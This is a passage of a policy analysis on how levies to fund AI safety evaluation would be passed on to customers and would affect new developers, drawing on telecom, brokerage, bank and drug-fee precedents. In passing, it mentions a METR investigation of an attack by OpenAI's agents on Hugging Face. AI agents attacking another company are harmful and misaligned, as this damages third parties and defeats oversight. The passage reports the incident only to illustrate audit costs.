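The trade confirmation still doesn't show who bears the cost. A broker that charges no commission earns money from other sources, such as interest on customers' uninvested cash and payments from trading firms for the right to handle its orders. If it could no longer list the fees separately, it could recover them by paying customers slightly less interest, and a broker that does list them may be offering better interest rates to compete for customers. A change of a few cents would be very hard to detect among these other sources of income.

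The SEC sets the Section 31 rate to raise the budget Congress gives it, so the rate falls when trading booms. It dropped from $22.10 per million dollars of sales in 2020 to $5.10 in early 2021, then rose to $22.90 in 2022. In May 2025 the SEC cut it to zero because it had already collected its budget for the year. New York's assessment on AI developers will also recover an agency's costs, but the SEC announces its rate in advance, so a broker can work out the fee on each sale at the moment of the trade.

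FINRA also collects a gross income assessment, a percentage of each member's revenue. For a large firm, the rate on most of its revenue has been well under 0.1 percent. Brokers don't normally list this charge on customers' trades, because it isn't based on individual trades. Membership dues for an AI standards body would probably resemble this assessment more than the trading activity fee.

### Universal service contributions

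The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires American telephone companies to pay into a fund that subsidises service in rural areas, for poor households and for schools, libraries and rural health clinics. Each company owes a percentage of its revenue from interstate and international calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets this percentage, called the contribution factor, every quarter by dividing the fund's expected needs by the industry's expected revenue from those calls.

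The factor rose from about 7 percent in 2001 to 38.1 percent in the last quarter of 2025 because the fund grew while the revenue subject to the charge shrank, as customers moved to broadband, which the charge doesn't cover. The rate needed to raise a fixed budget can therefore become very high if lawmakers don't update the revenue base.

Companies may recover their contributions from customers but don't have to. Since 2003, FCC rules have limited the line item for this charge to the contribution factor multiplied by the interstate part of the customer's bill. If $15 of a $40 monthly phone bill counts as interstate revenue, the company could add up to $5.72, or 14 percent of the original bill. Before 2003, some long-distance companies charged customers more than the factor, arguing that they also had to cover administrative costs and unpaid bills.

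Nearly every competitor faces the same contribution factor, and a company can advertise $40 a month and mention the extra charge in small print. A company that absorbed the contribution would give up $5.72 per customer each month, and its advertised price would still be $40. In theory, customers should bear most of an industry-wide charge under these conditions.

Some companies advertise the full price. In 2017 T-Mobile began selling mobile plans that included taxes and fees. If the factor rises during such a plan, T-Mobile has to pay the difference until it changes the plan's price. An AI developer that sells a $20 subscription would be in the same position if a levy rose.

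The FCC also has a rule for resellers that would suit AI. A telephone company generally doesn't owe the contribution on service it sells to another contributing company for resale, so only the sale to the final customer counts. A similar rule would keep a levy on AI revenue from counting the same $80 twice when a cloud company resells a developer's model.

### Bank levies

After the 2008 financial crisis, several European governments began charging banks according to the size of their balance sheets. Germany and Sweden put the money into special reserve funds, while Hungary, France and Britain put it into the general budget (Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk, 2013, *Incidence of Bank Levy and Bank Market Power*).

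Hungary's bank levy, introduced in 2010, was unusually heavy. Banks owed 0.15 percent on their first 50 billion forints of assets and 0.5 percent on the rest. A bank with assets of 2,000 billion forints would owe 9.8 billion, or 0.49 percent. If its income equaled 5 percent of its assets, the levy would take about a tenth of that income.

Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk studied whether banks with market power shift such a levy onto the customers least able to go elsewhere. In their model, a few banks compete to lend, and a tax on loans raises interest rates most for borrowers with inelastic demand. This follows from Weyl and Fabinger's formula. Suppose there are five equal banks and each group of borrowers has a constant elasticity of demand. The pass-through rate is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 1.67, for households if their elasticity is 0.5, and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or 1.11, for companies if theirs is 2.

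To test this, Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk, in the 2017 version of their paper, compared large banks with small banks, which faced a lighter levy. Suppose large banks raised their interest rate on household loans by 0.6 percentage points after 2010 and small banks raised theirs by 0.2. The method would attribute the 0.4-point difference to the heavier levy on large banks, assuming that the recession and other shocks affected both groups equally. They found that banks had shifted the levy to the customers with the least elastic demand, such as households.

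The gap between large and small banks' rates may understate how much the levy cost borrowers overall. When large banks raise their rates, small banks can raise theirs too and still attract borrowers.

Hungary based the levy on banks' balance sheets at the end of 2009, so a new loan did not increase a bank's bill. By Marshall's reasoning, the levy should have worked like the fixed tax on the gas company and left interest rates alone. Customers did not escape it, however, perhaps because the banks expected the government to update the base later or needed to rebuild their capital after a large and sudden bill. In either case, customers may still bear some of a levy that looks like a lump sum.

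Buch, Hilberg and Tonzer got a different result for Germany in *Taxing banks* (2016). The German levy, introduced in 2011, applied to banks' liabilities except customers' deposits and the first €300 million, so most small banks paid nothing. The banks that did pay lent less, which hurt borrowers, and offered depositors higher interest rates, probably because untaxed deposits had become more valuable to them. A study of loan interest rates alone would have missed both effects.

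### How far these cases apply to AI

The table compares the four charges with an evaluation levy that divides an agency's $50 million annual budget between OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Charge | Base | Size | Can the seller itemise it? | Can customers switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes | Revenue from one country's users | 2 to 5 percent of that revenue in the European cases | Easily, at a known rate | Marketplace sellers have few alternatives of Amazon's size |
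| Section 31 and trading activity fees | Value or number of securities sold | About 0.003 percent of a $10,000 sale | Easily, at a known rate | Easily, but other brokers face the same fees |
| Universal service contributions | Interstate and international revenue | 38.1 percent of that revenue in late 2025 | Easily, up to a legal limit | Usually, but competitors pay the same factor |
| Hungary's bank levy | Assets at the end of 2009 | Up to about 0.5 percent of assets a year | With difficulty, since no loan has its own charge | Less easily for households than for companies |
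| Evaluation levy | An agency's budget, divided among developers | 0.038 percent of revenue | With difficulty, unless the regulator sets a rate in advance | Easily for some software developers, but most businesses rarely do |

Digital services taxes are the closest match in who pays, because they also fall on a handful of very large technology companies, some of which would owe an evaluation levy too. But Britain's tax takes 2 percent of the revenue it covers, more than 50 times the evaluation levy's 0.038 percent. Google and Meta had a strong reason to recover the tax from customers, yet Meta waited six years to do so. A developer could plausibly wait much longer to recover the smaller levy, particularly while it is cutting prices to win customers.

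Companies can pass on even a small charge, as the brokers' fees show. Brokers can collect a few cents because they know the exact fee on each sale. If an evaluation levy had a published rate per dollar of revenue or per million tokens, a developer could just as easily add it to the bills of business customers who pay for usage. Under the method New York uses for cryptocurrency firms, a developer would learn its final share only after the year had ended, so it would have to guess the right surcharge. It would be more likely to treat the levy as overhead, as brokers treat FINRA's gross income assessment.

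Pass-through also depends on which competitors owe the levy. Telephone companies can recover their contributions partly because their main competitors must contribute too. An evaluation levy would cover the leading AI developers but not small ones, and companies that only host open-weight models would probably owe nothing. For customers who regard those models as close substitutes, Tsai's figure of 45 percent is a better guide than the full pass-through that Langenmayr and Muddasani found. Full pass-through is more relevant for a business that has built its product around Claude and hasn't tested anything else.

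The Hungarian study suggests that developers would try to recover the levy from the customers least likely to leave, as the banks did with households. For AI developers, these may be mid-sized businesses that pay list prices, since the largest customers can bargain and a $20 subscription is hard to raise by a cent. But Hungary's large banks faced a levy big enough to threaten their profits, and they were lending in a recession. A levy of $50 million would put far less pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which have large cash reserves, to pass the cost on.

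Lawmakers who expect developers to itemise a levy could copy the FCC's limit and cap any "safety fee" on the bill at the levy due on that customer's spending. This would stop developers from profiting by rounding up, as brokers can, but they could still raise their ordinary prices.

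## Does a levy make it harder for new developers to enter?

The prospect of a levy could deter a company from training its first frontier model, because it has no existing customers from whom to recover the charge. Brokers and telephone companies recover regulatory charges from customers they already have.

### How a charge can keep a company out

A flat charge costs a small developer more per customer. If two developers each owe $1 million a year, the one with 10 million subscribers needs 10 cents from each to cover it, while the one with 100,000 subscribers needs $10. The smaller developer can't easily charge $10 more when its customers could switch to the larger one. A levy proportional to revenue takes the same percentage from both.

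Having to pay a levy early is also a heavier burden on a start-up than on a large developer. If investors expect a start-up to return 25 percent a year, they will fund a $1 million payment today only if it brings in $1.56 million in two years. A large developer that can raise money at 10 percent needs the same payment to bring in only $1.21 million over that time.

New York's levy mostly avoids making entry harder because it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois uses the same threshold in a similar levy, enacted in July 2026 in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois counts the previous calendar year's revenue, so an independent start-up would have substantial sales before it owed anything. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a large retailer's new AI subsidiary could owe the levy on its first frontier model, but the retailer could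 afford it.

Uncertainty about future bills can also deter investors. In Illinois, each large developer must pay its pro rata share of the state's estimated costs for the current year, plus any deficit from earlier years. Suppose the state expects to spend $5 million, overspent by $2 million the year before, and splits the total equally among six developers. Each owes about $1.17 million. If one of the six has just crossed the revenue threshold, about $333,000 of its bill covers overspending from before it owed the levy. Neither the Illinois statute nor New York's contains a formula for dividing the costs, so the newcomer can't work out its bill in advance.

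### When established developers gain from a levy

In the earlier example, the $20 levy that kept a fifth developer out of the market also made the original four better off. Each makes a profit of $66 with the levy, but would have made about $8 without it, because the fifth would have entered. The four would gain from any levy between about $8, the smallest that keeps the fifth out, and about $78, where the levy would cost them as much as the competition would have.

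Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a large firm can gain from higher costs even if every rival stays in business. In their model, the large firm competes with many small ones that accept the market price. Suppose a new rule adds $3 to the small firms' cost per unit and $1 to the large firm's. If the small firms cut output and the price rises by $2 while the large firm sells as much as before, the large firm earns an extra $1 on every unit. Raising rivals' costs is profitable whenever the price at the large firm's existing output rises by more than its own average cost does. It also raises profit immediately, whereas a firm that starts a price war loses money at first and has to hope it can raise prices later.

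OpenAI or Google would have this reason to favour a levy only if it cost their smaller competitors more per sale, and if prices rose or a potential competitor stayed out as a result. Equal shares, a flat fee per model and compulsory audits can cost small competitors more per sale. A revenue levy costs them hardly any more. In the earlier three-developer example, the newcomer paid only 17.5 cents more than the specialist on an extra $1,000 of sales. If the levy exempts small competitors, it raises only the large developers' costs and gives those developers a reason to oppose it.

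A company's support for regulation is weak evidence that it wants to keep competitors out. OpenAI backed two California laws on AI auditing in September and called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A company that wanted to burden start-ups might do this, but so might one that already pays for outside tests and wants its competitors to pay for them too. The payment formula a company lobbies for would be better evidence of its motives, because flat membership dues and a low threshold would hurt small competitors most.

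### The levy compared with the other costs of entry

Even the smallest frontier model is expensive to train. Suppose a developer rents chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. The run of nearly 10^27 operations that Bornstein and Bedi described would cost almost ten times as much at the same rates. Neither figure includes failed runs or preliminary experiments.

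Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. If the same share applied to the $139 million model, its staff would cost between $57 million and $134 million. Competition for researchers has pushed up their pay since then, so the true figure may be higher.

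The FRONTIER Act's thresholds also suggest how much a new developer spends. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, says its yearly audits would apply to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on development, and taken in more than $50 million, during the previous three years. A developer that just met the spending threshold would have spent an average of about $333 million a year.

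If a newcomer with $500 million in revenue shared a $50 million annual levy with OpenAI and Anthropic in proportion to revenue, it would owe about $190,000, or 0.14 percent of the computing cost of the smallest frontier model. If five developers split the levy equally, the newcomer would owe $10 million, or 7 percent of that cost. Even $10 million would probably not stop a company that could raise the rest of the money, though it might delay the hiring of some researchers.

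A large regulator could cost far more. The Tech Trenches newsletter article *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* reports that FINRA collected $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from its member brokers in 2024. An AI standards body with the same income would charge the newcomer $3.7 million a year if dues were proportional to revenue, but $192 million if five members paid equal dues. The newcomer would pay less for this regulator under a revenue formula than for the $50 million one under equal shares.

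### Separating the levy from the testing rule

A new developer also has to do the compliance work that comes with a levy. From 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it protects its model weights and how it handles risks from its own internal use of its models. It must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It must also send the state summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. It has to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees and hire an independent auditor each year.

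If this took ten employees who cost $300,000 each, the developer would spend $3 million a year before paying the auditor. That is about 16 times its $190,000 share of the $50 million levy. If taxpayers paid the levy instead, the developer would save the $190,000 but would still need the ten employees.

Waiting up to 30 days for test results, as developers might under Hassabis's plan, could cost even more. A start-up with no other product and expenses of $20 million a month would spend about $20 million during a 30-day wait, whereas an established developer could keep selling its previous model. The delay would cost the start-up less if it used the time for its own final checks. The testing rule causes this delay, which would be just as long if the tests were free.

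Illinois can designate a federal law as a substitute for its own if the federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports. An audit under the FRONTIER Act might therefore meet Illinois's audit requirement too. This would help small developers most, because a second audit would take a larger share of their revenue.

### Would the standards body favour its founders?

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has revived the old objection that established companies can use industry-funded regulation to protect themselves from competition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* argued that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers "would face a much steeper climb". It attributed the fear of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies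 come to control the rules, to unnamed critics.

The newsletter Tech Trenches gives the most detailed version of the argument. It argues that the companies would pay for the body and help develop its first tests, so they could influence which models count as frontier models even without sitting on its board. Compliance would be a fixed cost, which OpenAI could cover easily; its global-affairs team grew from three people to 35 in 18 months. Cédric O, a co-founder of the French developer Mistral, warned during the debate over the EU's AI Act that a heavy regulatory burden could kill his company, which then had about twenty employees. Tech Trenches also argues that a 30-day hold would hurt American open-weight developers in particular, because people value being able to download their models for free and use them immediately.

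Some well-known critics have other concerns. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner, who says that self-regulation leads to conflicts of interest, and the technology analyst Carmi Levy, who calls the plan self-serving. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants independent audits and a clear path from voluntary to mandatory rules. These changes would probably make compliance more expensive for a new frontier developer. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, but that was in 2023, in the debate over President Biden's executive order on AI.

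Hassabis's essay contains several replies to the capture argument. He says "non-frontier models, say from startups or academia, would be exempt". Most of the board would be independent, with seats for technical experts and open-source representatives, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The exemption would protect most start-ups, including those that build products on other companies' models. But it wouldn't help a start-up that trained its own frontier model, as Tech Trenches points out. The exemption could also shrink over time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the efficiency of pre-training, the main stage of training a model, triples every year. At that rate, a model that costs $139 million to train today would cost about $5 million in three years. If the body defined frontier models by a fixed level of ability,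 small companies would soon be training them. Hassabis wants the body to update its thresholds regularly. Tech Trenches doubts that the body would raise them fast enough, since a delay might benefit its funders. A delay would also leave the funders with more members to share the bill.

Independent directors could vote to raise the threshold against the funders' wishes, but they would still rely on the companies for money and, at first, for help with the tests. A compulsory levy with a formula set in law would answer part of the capture objection better than voluntary dues, because the directors would have more freedom if the companies couldn't threaten to stop paying. Tech Trenches would go further and use public money, with independent tests from the first day and thresholds set by statute or public rule-making.

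### Pooled levies and compulsory audits

Requiring each developer to buy its own evaluation, instead of pooling the money, can be much harder on a newcomer. In Illinois, large developers must pay the levy and, from 2028, also hire their own auditor every year. A developer that crosses the revenue threshold after that date must start hiring an auditor 90 days after crossing it. The FRONTIER Act would add a more thorough assessment by a licensed verification organisation for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years.

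Nobody has yet published a price for these audits, but a recent investigation gives some idea of one component, the cost of model credits. The non-profit evaluator METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that this took about $400,000 in credits. The work lasted six days instead of the planned two, so the cost of an investigation can be hard to predict.

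$400,000 is 0.08 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.0005 percent for one with $80 billion. OpenAI provided the credits free, so it paid only for the computing power needed to run its own model. A newcomer whose model wasn't good enough for the job would have to buy credits from a competitor at the competitor's price. The $400,000 excludes the investigators' pay, and a yearly audit of a whole company would involve different work.

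The table assumes that testing costs $10 million for each of five developers, which together have $200 billion in revenue. It compares a newcomer with the largest of the five.

| How developers pay for testing | Newcomer, $500 million revenue | Largest developer, $80 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Each buys its own audit | $10 million (2% of revenue) | $10 million (0.0125%) |
| Pool with equal shares | $10 million (2%) | $10 million (0.0125%) |
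| Pool in proportion to revenue | $125,000 (0.025%) | $20 million (0.025%) |

The newcomer saves $9.875 million a year if contributions to the pool are based on revenue, because its larger competitors then pay for most of its tests. With equal contributions, it saves money only if the pool makes testing cheaper.

The table exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a large company usually has more models, staff and records to audit. King describes the FRONTIER Act's audit for the smaller group as lightweight, since the auditor would check only whether a developer was following its own safety framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends basic scrutiny for frontier AI generally and deeper scrutiny for the most advanced developers. But even a $2 million audit would cost the newcomer 0.4 percent of its revenue, 16 times what it would pay into the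 revenue-based pool.

King expects verifiers to compete on price, speed and quality, which could lower audit costs, but only if there are enough verifiers. Connecticut's new pilot programme, for example, will approve at most five verification organisations, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. If evaluators are scarce, they may serve their biggest customers first. A common fund could schedule tests by release date instead, though it would need a rule to stop its largest contributors from jumping the queue.

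Pooled funding could also make entry easier. A fund needs to design a test for biological-weapons knowledge only once, and can then use it on every developer's model, so a newcomer would not have to build its own team of biologists. The results could also help the newcomer win customers. A hospital that had never heard of it might trust its model more if the evaluators that tested Claude had given the model the same tests. Without a common fund, a start-up may need years to match an established developer's reputation for safety.

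The Institute for Law and AI would rather make developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers have their own money at stake when they assess a model. This would reduce the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose their auditors. But an insurer might charge a new developer more than an established one for the same cover, because the new developer would have no safety record.

California's new verification law, SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, imposes no levy. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says that it doesn't require any developer to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". The law requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving verification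 organisations. These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, provided it doesn't depend on the result.

Earlier versions of SB 813 would have let the state charge fees to the verifiers, which they could have passed on to developers. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would also have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The final law has neither provision, so a new developer owes nothing because of it.

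An audit could still become a commercial necessity. Under the final law, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. If established developers bought audits as a result, large customers might begin to expect them from every developer. From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from conducting audits used to comply with state law, which could reduce the supply of audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it feared that California's rules would differ from national and international ones, though SB 813 directs the agency to accept audits prepared for similar rules where practicable.

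### Evidence from privacy rules and drug fees

The best-known evidence that regulation can favour large technology companies comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as showing advertisements or counting visitors. One week after the law took effect, the websites had cut their use of vendors by 15 percent for EU users. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained market share.

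By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration across the whole market had returned to their earlier levels. The effect lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators scrutinised most.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect on smartphone apps, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In the paper's long-run model of the market, the law reduced both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

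These studies are better evidence about testing rules than about levies. GDPR restricted how companies could use personal data, and companies could be fined up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue for serious violations. An app developer might have left the market because its business depended on data it could no longer collect, even if complying would have cost nothing. An evaluation levy doesn't change what a developer may sell. Lawmakers can also make a levy proportional to revenue, which they can't do with the hours a company spends on paperwork.

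The companies affected also differ in size. GDPR applied to hobbyists whose apps earned almost nothing, so even a little work could make them give up, while New York's and Illinois's levies exempt companies anywhere near that small. The finding that websites dropped small vendors, perhaps because they trusted large ones to comply, may be more relevant. AI customers could similarly move to established developers if testing rules made them nervous about unfamiliar models.

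American drug review fees are a closer comparison to a levy. In the 2026 fiscal year, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application that included clinical data. A company must pay when it applies, before it may sell the drug. The FDA waives the fee for a company's first application if the company and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees and no approved drug on the market.

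Medical-device companies pay fees on a sliding scale. The standard fee for the most demanding type of application was about $579,000 in 2026. A company with sales of up to $100 million could pay a quarter of that, and one with sales of up to $30 million paid nothing for its first such application. These concessions show that Congress considered the fees a potential barrier for small companies, but they don't show how many companies the full fee would have deterred. The drug fees can also make entry easier, because they fund the reviewers who assess applications. A company with a single drug has the most to gain from a quick decision, and the FDA aims to decide on most standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review.

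Because the FDA sets its drug fees to raise a target amount, other companies pay slightly more to make up for the waivers. If AI developers split a $50 million levy by revenue, excusing the newcomer from its $190,000 share would raise OpenAI's and Anthropic's bills by less than 0.4 percent. If five developers split it equally, excusing one would raise each of the others' bills by 25 percent, from $10 million to $12.5 million.

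## How do size thresholds treat smaller developers?

Lawmakers who want to exempt small developers from a levy have to decide what "small" means. They can measure a developer's computing power, revenue, spending, or the abilities of its models. A company can be small on one measure and very large on another. The table compares the main tests in use or proposed.

| Scheme | Whom it covers | What they face |
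|---|---|---|
| New York, large developers | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | A share of the oversight office's costs |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10^26 operations, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A registration fee and a yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10^26 operations, over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | The same, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed organisation |
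| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | At least 10^25 operations, or designation by the European AI Office | Testing, security and reporting duties |
| Hassabis's standards body | Models with high enough benchmark scores | Testing before release, funded mostly by industry |
| Ofcom's online-safety fee | At least £250 million in worldwide revenue from regulated services, unless UK revenue is under £10 million | A percentage of that worldwide revenue |

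New York's RAISE Act originally used computing power to identify large developers. An amendment replaced that test with the $500 million revenue threshold California already used, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original version would also have covered cheaper models trained on the output of larger ones, if the computing cost at least $5 million, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS.

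The FRONTIER Act bases its tiers on both revenue and spending, and counts affiliates for both. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds by rule. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for frontier AI transparency, auditing or incident reporting. That clause is aimed at laws like New York's, so the federal tiers could replace the $500 million threshold.

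### How Ofcom chose its threshold

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, charges online platforms a fee to cover the cost of enforcing the Online Safety Act. The fee is unrelated to frontier AI, but it is a working levy with a revenue threshold. More than 40 providers notified Ofcom for the first charging year, and it sent invoices in October 2026 (Ofcom, *Online safety fees*, 2025). Each payer owes the same percentage of its revenue, which Ofcom had indicated would be 0.02 to 0.03 percent (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

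Before setting the threshold, Ofcom asked a sample of mostly large providers for their revenue. The total was between £350 billion and £400 billion, and the five largest accounted for over 90 percent of it. Ofcom could have set the threshold at £50 million, the upper end of the usual British revenue limits for small and medium-sized firms. If that had brought in a hundred more companies with £50 million each, they would have added only 1 to 2 percent to the total. They would have had to calculate their revenue and file evidence for it, and the largest companies' bills would have barely fallen.

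Ofcom thought any revenue threshold from £200 million to £500 million would work. It chose £250 million, near the bottom of the range, to share the cost among more companies. It rejected lower fees for loss-making companies, reasoning that any company with that much revenue could afford such a small percentage. It also rejected higher fees for riskier services, partly because companies might then understate the risks in their own assessments. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it exempted developers that reported low risks.

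The exemption for companies with less than £10 million in UK revenue lets them build up a British business before they owe anything, as the technology ministry noted when it approved the plan (DSIT, 2025). However, a company that reaches £10 million owes the percentage on all its worldwide revenue from regulated services. If the rate is 0.02 percent, a company with £10 billion in worldwide revenue from these services owes nothing when its UK revenue is £9.9 million. When its UK revenue reaches £10 million, it owes £2 million, a fifth of that UK revenue.

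New York does not exempt developers that earn little revenue in the state. A developer with $600 million in worldwide revenue, including $1 million from New York, owes its share of the assessment from the start.

### Notches and allowances

A threshold at which the total charge jumps, like Ofcom's £10 million, is called a notch. A company whose revenue rises slightly above it owes a large extra sum. Lawmakers can avoid the jump by charging only the revenue above an allowance. The bill then starts at zero and grows gradually, as it did under Germany's bank levy, which exempted the first €300 million of each bank's liabilities.

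Suppose six AI developers have to cover a budget of $30 million. Their revenues are just over $500 million, $5 billion, $14.5 billion, $30 billion, $50 billion and $50 billion, for a total of $150 billion. The table shows the bills for three of them under different formulas.

| Formula | Just over $500 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $5 million (1%) | $5 million (0.1%) | $5 million (0.01%) |
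| In proportion to revenue | $100,000 (0.02%) | $1 million (0.02%) | $10 million (0.02%) |
| In proportion to revenue above $500 million | Almost $0 | $918,000 (0.018%) | $10.1 million (0.02%) |

If developers above the threshold split the budget equally, the smallest pays a hundred times as large a percentage of its revenue as the largest. Its bill also jumps from zero to $5 million when its revenue crosses the threshold. Splitting the budget in proportion to revenue makes the percentages equal and shrinks the jump to $100,000. An allowance for revenue below the threshold removes the rest of the jump and raises the largest developers' bills by only about 1 percent.

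New York hasn't published a formula yet. The formula it chooses will matter more to a developer near the threshold than whether the threshold is $400 million or $600 million.

### Do companies stay small to avoid a charge?

The best-known evidence that firms stay small to avoid size thresholds comes from France. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. Many more firms had 49 employees than 50, the size at which a firm had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow a stricter procedure for large layoffs.

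Using a model in which better managers run larger firms, they estimated that the rules must have been as costly as a 2.3 percent tax on labour to cause this gap. They also estimated that the rules cost France 3.4 percent of GDP, mainly because wages didn't fall enough to keep everyone employed. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 0.9 percent. Some firms that reported 49 employees may have had more, since payroll records show a smaller cluster at that size than tax records do.

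Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied a purer example in Pakistan, where the income tax applied a single rate to a person's whole income and the rate rose at each bracket. For the self-employed, the rate rose from 5 to 7.5 percent at 300,000 rupees, so earning one more rupee added about 7,500 rupees in tax. Anyone who earned between 300,000 and about 308,100 rupees would have taken home more by earning exactly 300,000.

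Tax records showed large clusters of people just below the bracket thresholds. Yet most people who would have gained by reporting slightly less income didn't, perhaps because they didn't know about the notch or couldn't adjust their income precisely. Kleven and Waseem concluded that people's underlying response to tax rates was modest. The clusters were large because earning a few rupees above a notch raised a person's tax by more than the extra income.

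An AI developer would know exactly where the threshold was but would have much less reason to stay below it. If it kept 44 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, in line with PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's margin, it would need about $11.4 million more in revenue to make up for a $5 million levy. For a developer whose revenue doubles every year, that is less than two weeks' growth. A $100,000 levy would require only about $227,000 more in revenue.

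Staying small would also upset investors. At its share offering, Anthropic was worth about 19 times its annual revenue. A developer valued at the same multiple would lose over $200 million in value if it permanently gave up $11.4 million in annual revenue. Paying $5 million a year instead would reduce its value by about $50 million, if investors discount future costs at 10 percent a year.

The duties that apply above the threshold are a stronger reason to stay below it. In Illinois, the developer would also need compliance staff and, from 2028, an auditor. If these cost $3 million and $10 million a year, the notch would rise to $18 million, and the developer would need about $41 million in extra revenue to offset it. That is still only about six weeks' growth at the same pace. A company whose sales had stopped growing could stay near the threshold for years, like the French firms, and would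 have more reason to avoid crossing it.

A developer can stay below a revenue threshold more easily by changing when or how it reports sales than by turning away customers. A developer heading for $503 million could sign a few contracts in January instead of December and owe nothing for another year. It might also change how it reports sales through cloud companies. If customers pay $600 million and the cloud companies keep 20 percent, the developer could report either $600 million or $480 million, depending on whether accounting rules treat it or the cloud company as the seller. Ofcom tells companies to use the same method as in their financial statements, so they can't choose a different one just for the levy.

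A developer can avoid a computing threshold more easily because it plans each training run in advance. At the chip prices used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. A company planning to use 5 percent more than that could cut the run back, saving about $7 million in computing, and its model would be only slightly worse. If it had over $500 million in revenue and had never trained a frontier model, it would also avoid New York's assessment and all the other duties.

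Keeping models small to avoid the threshold works only for companies that are close to it. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the law's final wording, a frontier developer is one that "has trained" a frontier model or started to, so OpenAI could not avoid the definition by making its next model smaller. Later fine-tuning also counts towards the total, so a developer that stopped just short of 10^26 operations would have little room to improve its model.

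### Whom the tests miss

Suppose a laboratory has spent $3 billion over three years, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and taken in $40 million in revenue. It would owe nothing in New York. It would also fall outside both of the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers, because a developer has to exceed both the spending and revenue thresholds. The EU's test would cover the model if the laboratory offered it in the EU.

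Such a laboratory could easily afford to pay, since even $5 million is less than 0.2 percent of what it has spent. But lowering the revenue threshold wouldn't make it contribute much, because it would owe less than $3,000 a year if the levy were still 0.02 percent of revenue. To collect more, lawmakers would need a minimum payment or a formula that also counts spending.

New York counts affiliates' revenue, even when the companies' only link is a shared controlling owner. If an investment firm controls both an AI start-up and a supermarket chain, the start-up has to count the supermarkets' sales. If the levy is split equally among developers, the start-up could then owe as much as Google. The FRONTIER Act would exempt it from the yearly audit if the whole group had spent less than $1 billion on AI development. New York doesn't treat a minority investor as an affiliate unless it has control,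 so Google's stake in Anthropic presumably doesn't make the two companies affiliates.

A bank might take a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with one percent as much computing. The resulting model is over the threshold because New York counts the original training run too. But the law's definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, which suggests that the bank isn't one. DWT also reads the law as excluding companies that only build on others' models. On this reading, a start-up can sell a very capable adapted model without owing anything.

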